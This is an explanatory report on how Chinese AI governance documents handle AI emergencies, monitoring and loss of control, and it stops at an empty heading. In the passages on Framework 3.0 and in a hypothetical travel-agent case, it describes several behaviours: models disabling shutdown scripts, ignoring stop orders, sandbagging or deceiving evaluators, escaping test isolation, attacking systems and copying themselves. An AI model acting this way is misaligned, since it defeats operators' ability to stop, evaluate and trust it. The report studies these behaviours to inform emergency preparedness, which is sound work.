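# AI emergency response in China's AI safety governance frameworks

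## How China manages emergencies, and how AI came to be included

Since 2024 Chinese authorities have called for the country to monitor AI's risks and prepare for emergencies that AI might cause. They have done so in the AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guidance document with editions in September 2024, 2025 and 2026; in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, a diplomatic document of July 2025; and in speeches by Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader. Some of these texts mention that people could lose control of an AI system. Analysts disagree about how seriously to take these statements. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that the authorities now recognise AI as a potential source of catastrophe comparable to natural disasters, though it finds the mechanisms for preparing underdeveloped.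 Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, is more doubtful. Writing in DigiChina's *Forum*, a series of expert comments from a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy, about Xi's July 2026 speech, she finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the worries of AI safety researchers abroad.

### One Plan, Three Systems

AI is a late addition to the emergency system that China has been building since the early 2000s. The system's design is called "One Plan, Three Systems" (一案三制). The plan is the emergency plan (应急预案). The State Council's 2024 rules for managing such plans (*突发事件应急预案管理办法*) define it as a scheme that governments, companies and other organisations draw up in advance so that they can respond quickly and limit the damage. The three systems are the command structure (体制), the operating mechanisms officials use to detect, report and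 respond to emergencies (机制), and the body of law (法制).

China has thousands of emergency plans. The highest is the National Emergency Response Plan (*国家突发事件总体应急预案*), which the CCP Central Committee and State Council issued in February 2025. Below it are special plans for particular kinds of emergency, plans by single ministries, and local plans. In 2018 the Party leadership rebuilt the command structure and made a new Ministry of Emergency Management responsible for coordinating all these plans, according to a ministry official interviewed in *《突发事件应急预案管理办法》解读* (2024), which the petitions bureau of Xuancheng city republished.

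China's central statute on emergencies is the Emergency Response Law (National People's Congress, *中华人民共和国突发事件应对法*, 2024). The legislature passed it in 2007 and revised it in June 2024, and the revision took effect on 1 November 2024. The revision was part of an April 2020 legislative programme to fix weaknesses that Covid-19 had exposed, according to *June 2024* (2024), an issue of NPC Observer's newsletter on the Chinese legislature. Article 2 defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and requires emergency measures. There are four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents, and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and unrest.

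The law divides emergency management into four phases. The first is prevention and preparedness. In an earthquake zone, officials survey and register hazards, stock relief supplies, set aside shelters and hold drills. The second is monitoring and early warning, which suits epidemics better than earthquakes because an outbreak gives signs before it peaks. Governments run monitoring points and databases, collect reports, and issue warnings at four levels, rising from blue through yellow and orange to red. At orange or red, they can put rescue teams on standby and prepare isolation and treatment sites. The third phase is response and rescue. After an earthquake, this means finding and treating survivors, sealing off dangerous ground and repairing power, water and communications. In an epidemic, it can also mean restricting people's movement. The fourth is recovery and reconstruction, when the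 government in charge assesses the losses, draws up a rebuilding plan and reports on the causes and lessons.

This design fits AI awkwardly in two ways. The warning levels apply only to emergencies that allow a warning, and nobody yet knows how much warning there would be before a serious AI failure. The system is also territorial. The county where an emergency happens responds first and passes upward what it cannot contain, but a single AI model may serve users in every province at once. A higher authority takes over when an event crosses administrative borders, so the problem is more about speed than legal power. *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), from the government-affiliated China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), describes defences for AI security as still exploratory and says that traditional management adapts to AI less easily than to network or data security.

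The law itself mentions AI only as a tool. Article 56 encourages the use of AI, cloud computing and big data in handling emergencies. Jiang's *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (2025) reported that emergency management officials at all levels were making more use of a model called Jiu'an for workplace safety and disaster response. The Peking University newsletter *人工智能赋能应急管理体系和能力，筑牢国家安全发展防线* (2025) likewise responded to the new National Plan by discussing how AI could help carry it out. In June 2026 the State Council released a programme for modernising the emergency system by 2030. The official summary, Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026), covers workplace safety and natural disasters but does not mention AI as a hazard. Internet regulators are mainly responsible for hazards from AI.

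### Who writes AI policy, and with what force

The Party leadership sets the direction through the Politburo and Xi as general secretary. The State Council, China's cabinet, turns it into government policy. Most rules for AI services come from the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, which is also the office of the Party's commission on cyberspace. National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) drafts technical standards and issues the Framework under the CAC's guidance. CNCERT, the national computer network emergency response team, led the drafting of the Framework's 2025 edition.

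What these bodies publish differs greatly in force:

| Kind of document | Issuer | Example on AI | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, with new language on AI risk monitoring from October 2025 | Binding |
| Regulation | State Council, ministries, CAC | Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | Binding on the services it covers |
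| Recommended standard | National standards bodies | GB/T 45654-2025, security requirements for generative AI services | Voluntary in itself, but supplies criteria for assessments that the Interim Measures require |
| Non-binding framework | TC260 | The Framework | Guidance for later standards and rules |
| Diplomatic plan | World AI Conference | The Action Plan | An appeal to governments, companies and others |

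A document with low legal rank can still influence later rules. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting, expected in 2024 that new standards would largely follow the Framework and that future AI legislation would refer to it. The Action Plan seems less likely to shape domestic rules. The operative verb in its Chinese text, *人工智能全球治理行动计划* (World AI Conference, 2025), is "call on" (呼吁), and the call is addressed to the whole world.

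Party documents and leaders' speeches fall outside this ranking. A speech by Xi creates no legal duty for a company, but ministries take their priorities from it. The National Plan is not a statute, but officials who fail to write or rehearse the plans it requires face discipline. China still has no general AI law. Sun Xiaobo, the senior Foreign Ministry official for AI, told a United Nations meeting in August 2026 that the country was speeding up research into one, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

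### Two ambiguous words

The Chinese word 安全 covers both safety (protection against accidents) and security (protection against attackers and threats to the state), so translators have to choose between them. In his July 2026 speech, Xi asked how to guarantee 安全 when algorithms take part in decisions. The official English version, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System For Global AI* (Xi, 2026), uses "security", while *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Xi, 2026), a translation edited by the newsletter Sinocism, uses "safety". A Chinese document on "AI security" may therefore concern leaked data or a hacked chatbot, a system that escapes its operators, or all of these.

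"Loss of control" (失控) has a similar range of meanings. In what can be called the operational sense, an AI system malfunctions or acts outside its instructions, and its operators have to step in. The CAC and other agencies used the term this way in their May 2026 guidelines on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, algorithm manipulation and software vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times. The takeover sense is far graver. The 2024 Framework does not rule out that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. Engineers can deal with an operational failure by shutting the agent off and restoring a backup. In a takeover, by definition, shutting it off no longer works, so a procedure written for operational failures may be of little use.

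### How AI entered the emergency system

The National Plan of February 2025 was the first new version in nearly twenty years. Clause 3.2.1 directs local authorities and ministries to improve "comprehensive monitoring" (综合监测) to catch early signs of a possible emergency. The long list of areas to monitor includes weather, earthquakes, forests, traffic, infectious diseases, plant pests, financial irregularities and network data security, and ends with AI security.

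Zhang and colleagues describe this list as areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention". They note that it puts AI next to earthquakes and infectious diseases, and conclude that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. The Chinese wording is slightly different. "Mass monitoring and prevention" (群测群防) appears in the following clause, where the drafters ask officials to combine this kind of public vigilance with professional monitoring. The phrase is familiar from landslide control, where residents keep watch on the slopes. The list that includes AI covers things to monitor, while the list of emergencies is in clause 1.3 and does not include AI. The nearest entries there are cybersecurity, network data and information security incidents, which the drafters class as accidents, together with factory and nuclear accidents. Clause 2.1 gives the coordination of those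 incidents to the CAC in its Party capacity, and the CAC would presumably coordinate the response to an AI emergency too.

The entry still matters because the Central Committee and the State Council jointly backed it, and the monitoring is meant to detect events that could seriously harm society. Whoever added AI thought it could lead to such an event, though not necessarily a catastrophe. China grades emergencies on four levels, and county governments handle the lowest. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a catastrophe at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. Many events that the monitoring is meant to catch, such as an outbreak of crop pests, would normally fall well short of that. Either a wave of AI-assisted fraud or an AI takeover would justify the entry.

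Although the National Plan includes AI in its list of emergencies, it sets no threshold for declaring an AI emergency and contains no measures specific to one. It leaves such details to special and ministerial plans. One general clause might matter in an extreme case, since it directs officials to raise the response level decisively for low-probability, high-risk events. The Framework is better evidence that Chinese authorities have catastrophe in mind, because it explicitly describes the takeover scenario.

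On 25 April 2025, two months after the National Plan, the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The first was in 2018. At these regular meetings, an outside expert lectures and then Xi speaks. According to Xinhua's official account, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), Xi called for "systems for technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response". This wording closely matches two of the law's four phases, "monitoring and early warning" and "response". However, most of the account is about chips, research and industry.

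In DigiChina's *Forum* on the session, Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety in China, called a whole paragraph on safety unusual for such a high-level document and noted that the leadership had never before called AI risks "unprecedented". They also pointed out that Xi named no particular technology or scenario when he publicly told officials to build an emergency response system, so a discussion of the most advanced risks was plausible but unconfirmed. Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology was struck more by the continuity with earlier Party statements and the absence of any reference to large language models or artificial general intelligence.

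The following month, the State Council Information Office published a white paper on national security, *新时代的中国国家安全* (2025). Zhang and colleagues quote its aim of "agile governance, tiered management, and rapid, effective response". In the Chinese text, this is something China will achieve "gradually" (逐步) across emerging fields as a whole, including biotechnology and nuclear safety. On AI specifically, the government promises a system of supervision and assessment, along with protective measures. The white paper lists emergency handling as one of six mechanisms for data security and mentions emergency plans for biosecurity, but it includes neither for AI.

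In a keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi again asked for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, now for a broader purpose: to prevent abuse and malicious use, and to "ensure that AI is always under human control". He also said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Arcesati identifies this as Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI; in January he had raised it at a Politburo session about future technologies in general. She also warns that "control" in Chinese AI policy can mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, saw the prominence Xi gave to AI risks as a real change of posture, but left open whether action would follow.

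Xi could have meant either sense of loss of control, since both fit his sentence. The speech is also poor evidence of how far China's own preparations had come, because Xi addressed his call for emergency response systems to all countries. When he described China's own work on AI safety, he listed laws, regulations, policies, mechanisms, application norms and ethical principles, but not emergency response.

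## What the Framework and the Action Plan say

The first edition of the Framework puts loss of control at the end of a list of ethical worries, while in the third it is one of five governing principles. The Action Plan came out between the first two editions, and its passage on AI safety largely restates measures from the first.

### From a future danger to reported behaviour

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) divides risks into those inherent in the technology and those that arise from its use. The last risk listed is an AI takeover. Clause 3.2.4(c) describes it in one sentence, in which AI might gather resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seize control. The Framework classes this as an ethical risk, alongside social discrimination and changing attitudes to work and having children. It places the scenario in the future and describes no warning signs.

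The same edition of the Framework also mentions loss of control in an operational sense. Clause 3.2.2(a) covers AI in finance, energy, telecommunications and traffic, with self-driving cars and medical diagnosis among its examples. It lists loss of control through improper use or outside attack, along with degraded performance and interrupted service, as a threat to people's safety and property. The Framework does not connect this kind of failure with the takeover scenario.

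In Framework 2.0, published in September 2025, TC260 added a principle on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. China Daily (2025) quoted Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, who called the change a "major leap" in governance logic, from preventing risks in general to keeping the technology under human control. Wang also wrote in a commentary that the Framework was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. Because the CAC published the commentary on its website, it probably reflects how the regulator wanted people to read the new edition. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also saw growing concern about loss of control.

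The 2025 edition also includes a scenario, quoted by China Daily, of sudden "leaps" in AI's intelligence. A leap would be especially hard to prepare for, because officials watching for gradual growth in dangerous abilities could find that a system had gone from harmless to dangerous between two assessments.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) states in its preface that AI has already shown a "self-accelerating" tendency (自加速态势), in which models learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves. It calls for vigilance about whether the speed and direction of development will outrun human foresight and control. A summary printed with Thorbecke's newspaper column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says that AI "may show" such a tendency, but the Chinese wording (已显现出) means that it has already appeared.

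The opening of the first chapter now commits TC260 to studying common norms for dealing with "catastrophic risks" (灾难性风险) from AI. In 2024, the principle on safety included a commitment to timely measures against risks to national security, the public interest and individual rights, and the 2026 version adds risks to human survival and development.

The more telling change is that TC260 now lists the behaviour itself among ordinary model defects such as hallucination (clause 2.1.1(d) of the 2026 edition, on behaviour that departs from expectations). The clause says that to complete a task, a model may break rules, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. The model may even deceive its evaluators, hide its abilities or refuse a user's instructions. In 2024, acquiring outside resources was part of the distant takeover scenario, but the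 2026 edition treats it as a defect that developers should expect in the models they are building.

A box below the clause describes cases from industry reports, without naming any model or company. Some models kept working after a user told them to stop, by altering or disabling the shutdown script. Others recognised that they were being evaluated and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Still others, trying to raise their test scores, exploited flaws in their environment, escaped isolation and broke into real outside systems. TC260 concludes that such behaviour challenges people's ability to control and interrupt AI, and makes safety evaluations less reliable.

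These cases fall between the two senses of loss of control. A model that disables its shutdown script to finish a task has not tried to seize power from humanity, but operators can no longer handle the malfunction in the usual way, by switching the system off. An emergency plan that starts with an operator shutting the model down would need a second method, such as cutting its power or network access from outside, and a way to detect the problem without relying on the model's own reports of what it has done.

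Clause 2.2.3(c) also bears on early warning. It describes an agent that has a legitimate task, oversteps its rules, forms the intention to attack and carries out a cyberattack by itself. According to the clause, in severe cases this could cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without warning (无预警). China's warning levels would be of little help in such cases, and the outcome would depend on how quickly people responded. A second box notes that advanced models in research and tests have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken through the limits of test environments and connected to outside networks.

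TC260's 2026 edition still includes the takeover scenario. Its chapter on risks starts by saying that AI might even escape human control, and classes this as a "derivative" risk. TC260 created that category in 2025 for AI's wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses and energy use, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The 2026 edition therefore treats unauthorised behaviour as a technical defect and escape from human control as a consequence for society, although the first could lead to the second.

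### What the 2024 edition asks people to do

TC260's Framework 1.0 covers emergencies mainly in clause 5.7. It calls for continuous tracking of vulnerabilities, defects, threats and incidents, and a mechanism for developers and service providers to report and share information. It also calls for an emergency response mechanism for AI incidents, with emergency plans and drills. These are the standard tools of Chinese emergency management.

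Other clauses give tasks to particular groups. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to suggest diagnoses, and the system starts making dangerous mistakes. Under clause 6.2(f), the company providing the service should have real-time risk monitoring that could detect this. The company should also maintain a minimum level of service during faults and attacks (6.2(g)) and promptly report the incident to the "competent authorities" (6.2(h)). The developer should be able to return a commercial product to an earlier version (6.1(f)). The hospital, as a user in a key sector, should have backed up its data (6.3(f)) and kept the AI under human authorisation and control (6.3(h)). It should also be able to switch swiftly to human or traditional methods (6.3(i)), which here would mean doctors making diagnoses without the system.

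This is a sensible procedure for a malfunction. It covers prevention, monitoring and response, but gives less attention to recovery, the fourth phase of emergency management. It provides for backups and a return to earlier versions, but TC260 does not ask anyone to investigate the causes afterwards. The Emergency Response Law requires governments to do so after an emergency.

The procedure would help much less in the takeover scenario in the same document. Returning to human methods would protect the hospital's patients but would not stop a system that had already copied itself to computers elsewhere. The best time to catch such a system is before release, in the developer's laboratory. TC260's ten guidelines for developers include testing models in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and finding reliable "alignment algorithms" to keep ethical risks controllable, but they do not include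 testing whether a model can copy itself, acquire resources or resist being switched off.

### Which emergencies the drafters had in mind

The table that closes Framework 1.0 matches each risk with technical countermeasures and broader governance measures. It appears to list the emergency mechanism of clause 5.7 for only one group, "Risks from AI systems", which covers flaws and backdoors in development tools, threats to computing infrastructure, and the risk that foreign export restrictions will cut off supplies of chips and software. For the risk of uncontrollable AI, the technical countermeasure is clause 4.2.4(b). It states that AI systems in key sectors should have highly efficient emergency management and control measures. The key sectors are government departments, critical information infrastructure, and areas that directly affect public safety and health.

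The pairing suggests that TC260 wrote its clause on plans and drills mainly with cybersecurity incidents in mind, such as a backdoor in a widely used software library or an attack on a computing cluster. Clause 5.7 supports this reading, since it starts with vulnerabilities and defects in software and hardware. For a takeover, TC260 seems to have thought first of protecting vital services. It wanted power grids and hospitals to have emergency controls, but left open how anyone would contain the AI system itself.

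The table doesn't support much more than that, because some of its other pairings are odd. It matches malfunctions in traffic or energy systems with clause 4.2.2(b), which is about tracing the end use of AI to keep it out of weapons manufacture. It also lists the emergency controls in 4.2.4(b) as one response to AI's effect on the "traditional social order", including views on employment and education. Somebody may have filled it in quickly. Clause 5.7 itself refers to AI safety and security incidents without limiting the type, so an agency that wanted to plan for a takeover could rely on it.

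### What the later editions added

The most concrete addition of 2025 was a scale of five risk grades: low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. SESEC explains that the grade depends on where and how widely people use the AI, and on how intelligent it is. A simple chatbot in one shop would presumably come near the bottom, and a highly autonomous system running a national power grid near the top. TC260 was inviting experts to help write a national standard on classifying and grading AI applications.

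These grades classify the risk of a use of AI so that people can choose safeguards in advance, whereas China's four emergency levels classify events. A system may run for years without incident despite an "extremely serious" risk grade, or fail badly despite a low one. A response plan based on the grades would have to specify what kind of failure, at which grade, triggers which action.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, an analysis in a newsletter on technology policy, compares the 2024 edition to a declaration and the 2025 edition to an instruction manual. It counts more than 30 safety measures across research, deployment, operation and use. The technical and governance measures include kill switches, evaluation systems and shared risk databases, and operators should keep logs. A kill switch is closer to an emergency response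 than most of the 2024 measures because it lets someone stop the system itself. However, the two editions differ less than Geopolitechs suggests. The analysis gives version rollback as an example of the new detail, but TC260 had already asked developers for that in 2024.

Xinhua's release notice for the 2026 edition, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre as contributors. The notice does not present the list as complete, so CNCERT may have taken part again, but it no longer has the leading place it had in 2025.

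The 2026 edition links emergency response to loss of control. In principle 1.5, "trustworthy application, preventing loss of control" (可信应用、防范失控), TC260 calls for stronger prevention of prominent risks such as agents' behaviour getting out of control. It also supports building a system of laws and regulations, technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, to prevent abuse and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The wording closely follows Xi's speech in Shanghai two months earlier, which TC260 seems to have turned into a principle for standards and guidance.

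The principle's only example of loss of control is the conduct of agents, which is nearer to the operational sense, but its final aim, AI always under human control, also covers a takeover. TC260 wants to "promote the building" (推动构建) of this system, so it regarded the system as unfinished in September 2026. China already had some emergency arrangements for AI by then, as TC260 had issued its separate Response Guidelines for generative AI services a year earlier.

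The Framework also has an appendix that sets out a risk management framework for agents. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, explained in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that agents get this emphasis because models have moved from answering questions to carrying out tasks, so their actions online now have effects in the physical world. Wen added that the Framework is not mandatory but that regulators may use it as a benchmark when they supervise AI products. A company that ignored it could therefore be in a weak position if an inspector asked how it had prepared for an incident.

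*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report from the state broadcaster China National Radio, describes how the work should be divided. Government departments concentrate on rules, standards, monitoring and assessment. Companies build safety into every stage from design to withdrawal, and improve their internal emergency procedures so that they can detect, locate and deal with problems. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance said that industry bodies could pass incident information to users and security firms.

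In the same report, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's Data and Technology Support Centre, said that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of models' guardrails. If such testing is missing, the monitoring that principle 1.5 calls for lacks part of what it depends on. However, Wang was speaking about compliance in general and did not mention preparations for a loss of control.

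### The Action Plan

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025, official English text) deals with AI safety in the tenth of its 13 points. It proposes timely risk assessment, targeted measures for prevention and response, management by category and tier, and a system for testing AI. It also calls for promoting "the sharing of information as well as the development of emergency response".

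The Action Plan takes much of this from Framework 1.0. Its phrase on information and emergency response nearly repeats the heading of clause 5.7, and tiered management, traceability and data protection are the subjects of clauses 5.1 to 5.3. The Action Plan omits the practical part of clause 5.7, which covers emergency plans and drills. It also omits the takeover scenario and does not mention loss of control, although its preamble refers to "unprecedented risks" and makes controllability one of the aims.

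The omission is weak evidence about what Chinese officials feared in July 2025, since TC260 had described a takeover the year before and did so again two months later. It more likely reflects the Action Plan's aim of winning broad agreement, which is easier if the plan keeps to measures that few would oppose. Most of its 13 points concern development, infrastructure, data and help for poorer countries, and it addresses "all parties": governments, international organisations, companies, research institutions, social organisations and individual citizens.

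The Action Plan calls for sharing information but creates no channel for doing so. If a Chinese laboratory lost control of a model that then spread to servers abroad, the plan does not specify whom the laboratory should contact or how soon. TC260's 2026 Framework treats the World AI Cooperation Organization as a platform for international work on aligning development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, but does not include warning other countries about incidents among the tasks it lists there.

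### The four texts compared

| | Framework 1.0 (2024) | Framework 2.0 (2025) | Framework 3.0 (2026) | Action Plan (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Yes, as a future takeover (3.2.4(c)) and as a malfunction (3.2.2(a)) | Yes, in a governing principle | Yes, in principle 1.5 and as a derivative risk | No, though controllability is an aim |
| Monitoring | Providers monitor risks in real time (6.2(f)) | Operators keep logs, according to Geopolitechs | Technical monitoring and risk warning (1.5) | Timely risk assessment (point 10) |
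| Emergency plans and drills | Both, with a response mechanism (5.7) | Kill switches and version rollback, according to Geopolitechs | An emergency response system (1.5); better company procedures, according to CNR | Emergency response in general; no plans or drills |
| Reporting | Providers promptly report incidents to the authorities (6.2(h)) | Shared risk databases, according to Geopolitechs | Industry bodies pass on incident information, according to Tang | Information sharing; no duty to report |
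| Who must act | Developers, providers and users | Those who develop, deploy, operate and use AI | Government, companies, industry bodies and the public | "All parties" worldwide |

Neither Framework 1.0 nor the Action Plan defines a trigger, meaning an event that turns a technical problem into an emergency. In clause 5.1 of Framework 1.0, TC260 proposes registering AI systems above "a certain threshold" of computing and reasoning capacity, but it gives no figure, and the threshold would not determine when an emergency begins. A provider whose model had disabled its own shutdown script would have to judge for itself whether to report this as an incident or simply repair it as a fault.

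Neither text names a lead agency. Providers should report to the "competent authorities", which could mean the CAC, the police or the ministry in charge of the sector. Clause 5.7 is vaguer still, because its subject is "we". The chapter's introduction refers to research institutions, service providers, users, government authorities, industry associations and social organisations, so it is unclear who should write the emergency plans or run the drills. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, classifies TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* as applying mainly to the private sector. On that reading, companies would prepare for their own incidents, and no one would be responsible for preparing for an emergency that involved several companies at once.

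Providers should report "promptly", and the response to incidents should be timely and rapid, but there is no deadline in hours or days either. Principle 1.5 of the 2026 edition has the same three gaps. TC260 sets out the parts of a system there but doesn't say what activates it, who runs it or by when it should be in place.

The 2024 edition also gives officials no power to shut a system down. Under the closest provision, clause 6.2(i), providers should reserve the right in their contracts to end a service early if users misuse it. That helps against malicious customers, but not when the model is the problem and the provider is unwilling to act. The kill switches in the 2025 edition would make a shutdown technically possible, but a law or regulation would still have to give officials the authority to order one.

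## Operating guidance and what has been done in practice

The Framework does not define when an AI fault becomes an emergency. In its Response Guidelines, TC260 gives a partial definition for companies that offer generative AI to the public. It opened a draft for comment on 18 December 2024, closed the consultation 13 days later and adopted the final text on 15 September 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security*. The non-binding Guidelines are meant to help providers carry out the Interim Measures of 2023.

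### The Response Guidelines

A provider first has to classify the incident. There are ten categories, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains that TC260 took them from GB/T 20986-2023, China's general standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents. That standard lists malicious software, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, rule-breaking operations, latent hazards, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other".

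Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* describes how three of these incident types apply to generative AI. Content incidents involve harmful or illegal output, such as hacking techniques. Data incidents include leaks, tampering and poisoned training data. In a cyberattack, someone alters the model or takes the service offline.

None of the ten categories is a very good fit for an AI that acts against its operator's instructions. The general standard uses "abnormal behaviour" mainly for unusual access or traffic on a network, though the name itself would fit. "Rule-breaking operations" includes the abuse of permissions, which is roughly what such an AI does, but the category seems to be about people. A provider could choose either of these, or "other". Concordia AI found no reference to loss of control in the Guidelines and only brief references to AI-driven cyberattacks.

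Next, the provider grades the incident by the importance of the service and data affected, the business loss and the harm to society. Large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security would be Level 1, "especially major". A mass leak of sensitive personal data would be Level 2, "major". Levels 3 and 4 are "significant" and "general". Because these criteria mostly measure damage, a model that copied itself to an outside server and then did nothing might get a low grade, even if its operators found this alarming.

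Digital Policy Alert and Concordia AI describe the provider's tasks in each phase:

| Phase | Management | Technical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Preparedness | Response strategy; plans for each category and level; a response team; escalation procedures; training and drills | Knowledge base of risks; keyword and test libraries; data protection; secure settings; defences against attack |
| Monitoring and early warning | Monitoring strategy and data analysis | Real-time monitoring of the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and of system traffic; automatic alerts |
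| Response | Assess the incident, activate the plan, investigate and report | Suspend the service or retrain the model; restore and test the service |
| Review and improvement | Audits, regular evaluations and simulation exercises | Updates to strategies, manuals and training |

Providers should report incidents at Level 3 and above immediately, and Level 4 incidents through routine channels. Unlike the Emergency Response Law, the Guidelines put recovery in the response phase and keep the final phase for learning from the incident.

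The keyword libraries suggest that TC260 was thinking largely of chatbots that produce forbidden content. Outside analysts also read the Guidelines this way. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) puts content control in its headline, though it notes that the Guidelines also address cyberattacks. Still, a company whose response team has practised with a misinformation incident would be better placed to handle a runaway agent than a company with no team.

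### The rules beside the Guidelines

GB/T 45654-2025, the national standard on security requirements for generative AI services, took effect in November 2025. Before launch, a provider should document its training data and its plan for monitoring the service, then test the model against 31 listed risks, including illegal content, discrimination, unfair commercial practices, violations of individual rights and unreliable service. The provider should also have a plan for security emergencies. Zhang and colleagues point out that a February 2024 version included an instruction to pay attention to long-term risks, such as AI that copies itself, writes malware or helps make biological or chemical weapons. These are not among the 31 risks in the final standard. In an introduction to its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), Georgetown's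 Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) doubts that the stricter requirements can be enforced while Chinese companies compete so fiercely.

The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025 and added Article 20 on AI. Under the article, the state is to support AI research, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring, assessment and oversight. Concordia AI notes that the article is in the chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity and creates no new obligations for developers.

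The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closer to addressing the problem of control. According to The Straits Times, developers should improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its autonomous decisions. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* summarises a 90-page report on agents published by TC260. The report identifies 11 threats, mostly near-term ones such as data leaks and unauthorised use of tools, but its remedies include limits on autonomy and "system intervention mechanisms". Agent safety is one of TC260's priorities for 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*.

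The firmest duties come from general cybersecurity law. When an incident occurs, network operators must immediately activate their emergency plans, take remedial action and report to the authorities, according to the law firm CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents*. Since 1 November 2025, a CAC regulation has set out how to report. It covers all network operators in China, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025), so it presumably applies to any company that offers AI online.

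Operators, including AI companies, must report an incident only if it reaches at least the "relatively large" level, for example when a leak exposes the personal information of more than a million people. Most operators then have four hours to make a first report to the provincial cyberspace office, while operators of critical infrastructure have one hour. Operators that do not yet know the details can send a partial report first. A full report is due within 30 days of the incident's resolution, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*.

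The thresholds can be high. An older grading guide from December 2023, *网络安全事件分级指南*, gives examples for the top level: critical infrastructure completely out of service for six hours, a leak of 100 million people's personal information, or direct losses of 100 million yuan. None of the top-level examples is about whether the operator can still control the system.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, a travel company lets customers book through a generative AI agent that also has permission to clean up the company's database. While removing duplicate entries, the agent deletes 300,000 live bookings, and it carries on after an engineer orders it to stop. Judging by the accounts of Concordia AI, Digital Policy Alert and The Straits Times, China's actual guidance leaves something unanswered at every stage of such an incident.

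**Detection.** The company monitors the model's inputs and outputs and the system's traffic, so a burst of database activity might set off an automatic alert. However, the agent is using permissions the company gave it, and each deletion looks like ordinary tidying. The agent guidelines call for the ability to discover improper behaviour, but there is no test for when a permitted action becomes improper and no list of actions a company should log.

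The company would probably grade the incident Level 3 or 4, because it has lost money and its customers have lost their bookings, but the harm to society is small. The most worrying part of the incident is that the agent ignored the stop order, yet this has no clear effect on the grade. It is also unclear whether the company should grade the damage so far or the damage it expects if the agent keeps going.

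The company should report a Level 3 incident immediately but can report a Level 4 incident routinely. Because it grades its own incident, it has a reason to choose Level 4. The CAC's four-hour deadline may not apply, since the company deleted personal data rather than leaking it and may not have lost enough money to cross another threshold. If the company falls under the industry ministry, it may also have to follow the ministry's trial emergency plan for data security incidents (*工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*), which counts data destruction as an incident. The guidance does not make clear which authority would lead, or whether the company must report a disobeyed stop order if little damage resulted.

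**Containment.** The Guidelines suggest suspending the service or retraining the model. Suspending the booking service would shut out customers but might leave the agent running on the company's servers, and retraining would take too long. Engineers would more likely revoke the agent's database credentials, disconnect the server or ask the cloud provider to switch it off. The agent guidelines call for the ability to block an agent, but there is no prescribed fallback if the agent ignores the first command. It is also unclear who could order the cloud provider to act if the travel company hesitated.

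**Review.** After restoring the bookings from a backup and testing the service, the company should audit what happened and update its plans. If the CAC's reporting rules applied, the company's full report would have to say who was responsible. Responsibility could be hard to assign because the travel company granted the permissions but another firm may have built the model. No rule seems to require warning other companies that use the same model, although their agents might ignore a stop order too.

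### The response to OpenClaw

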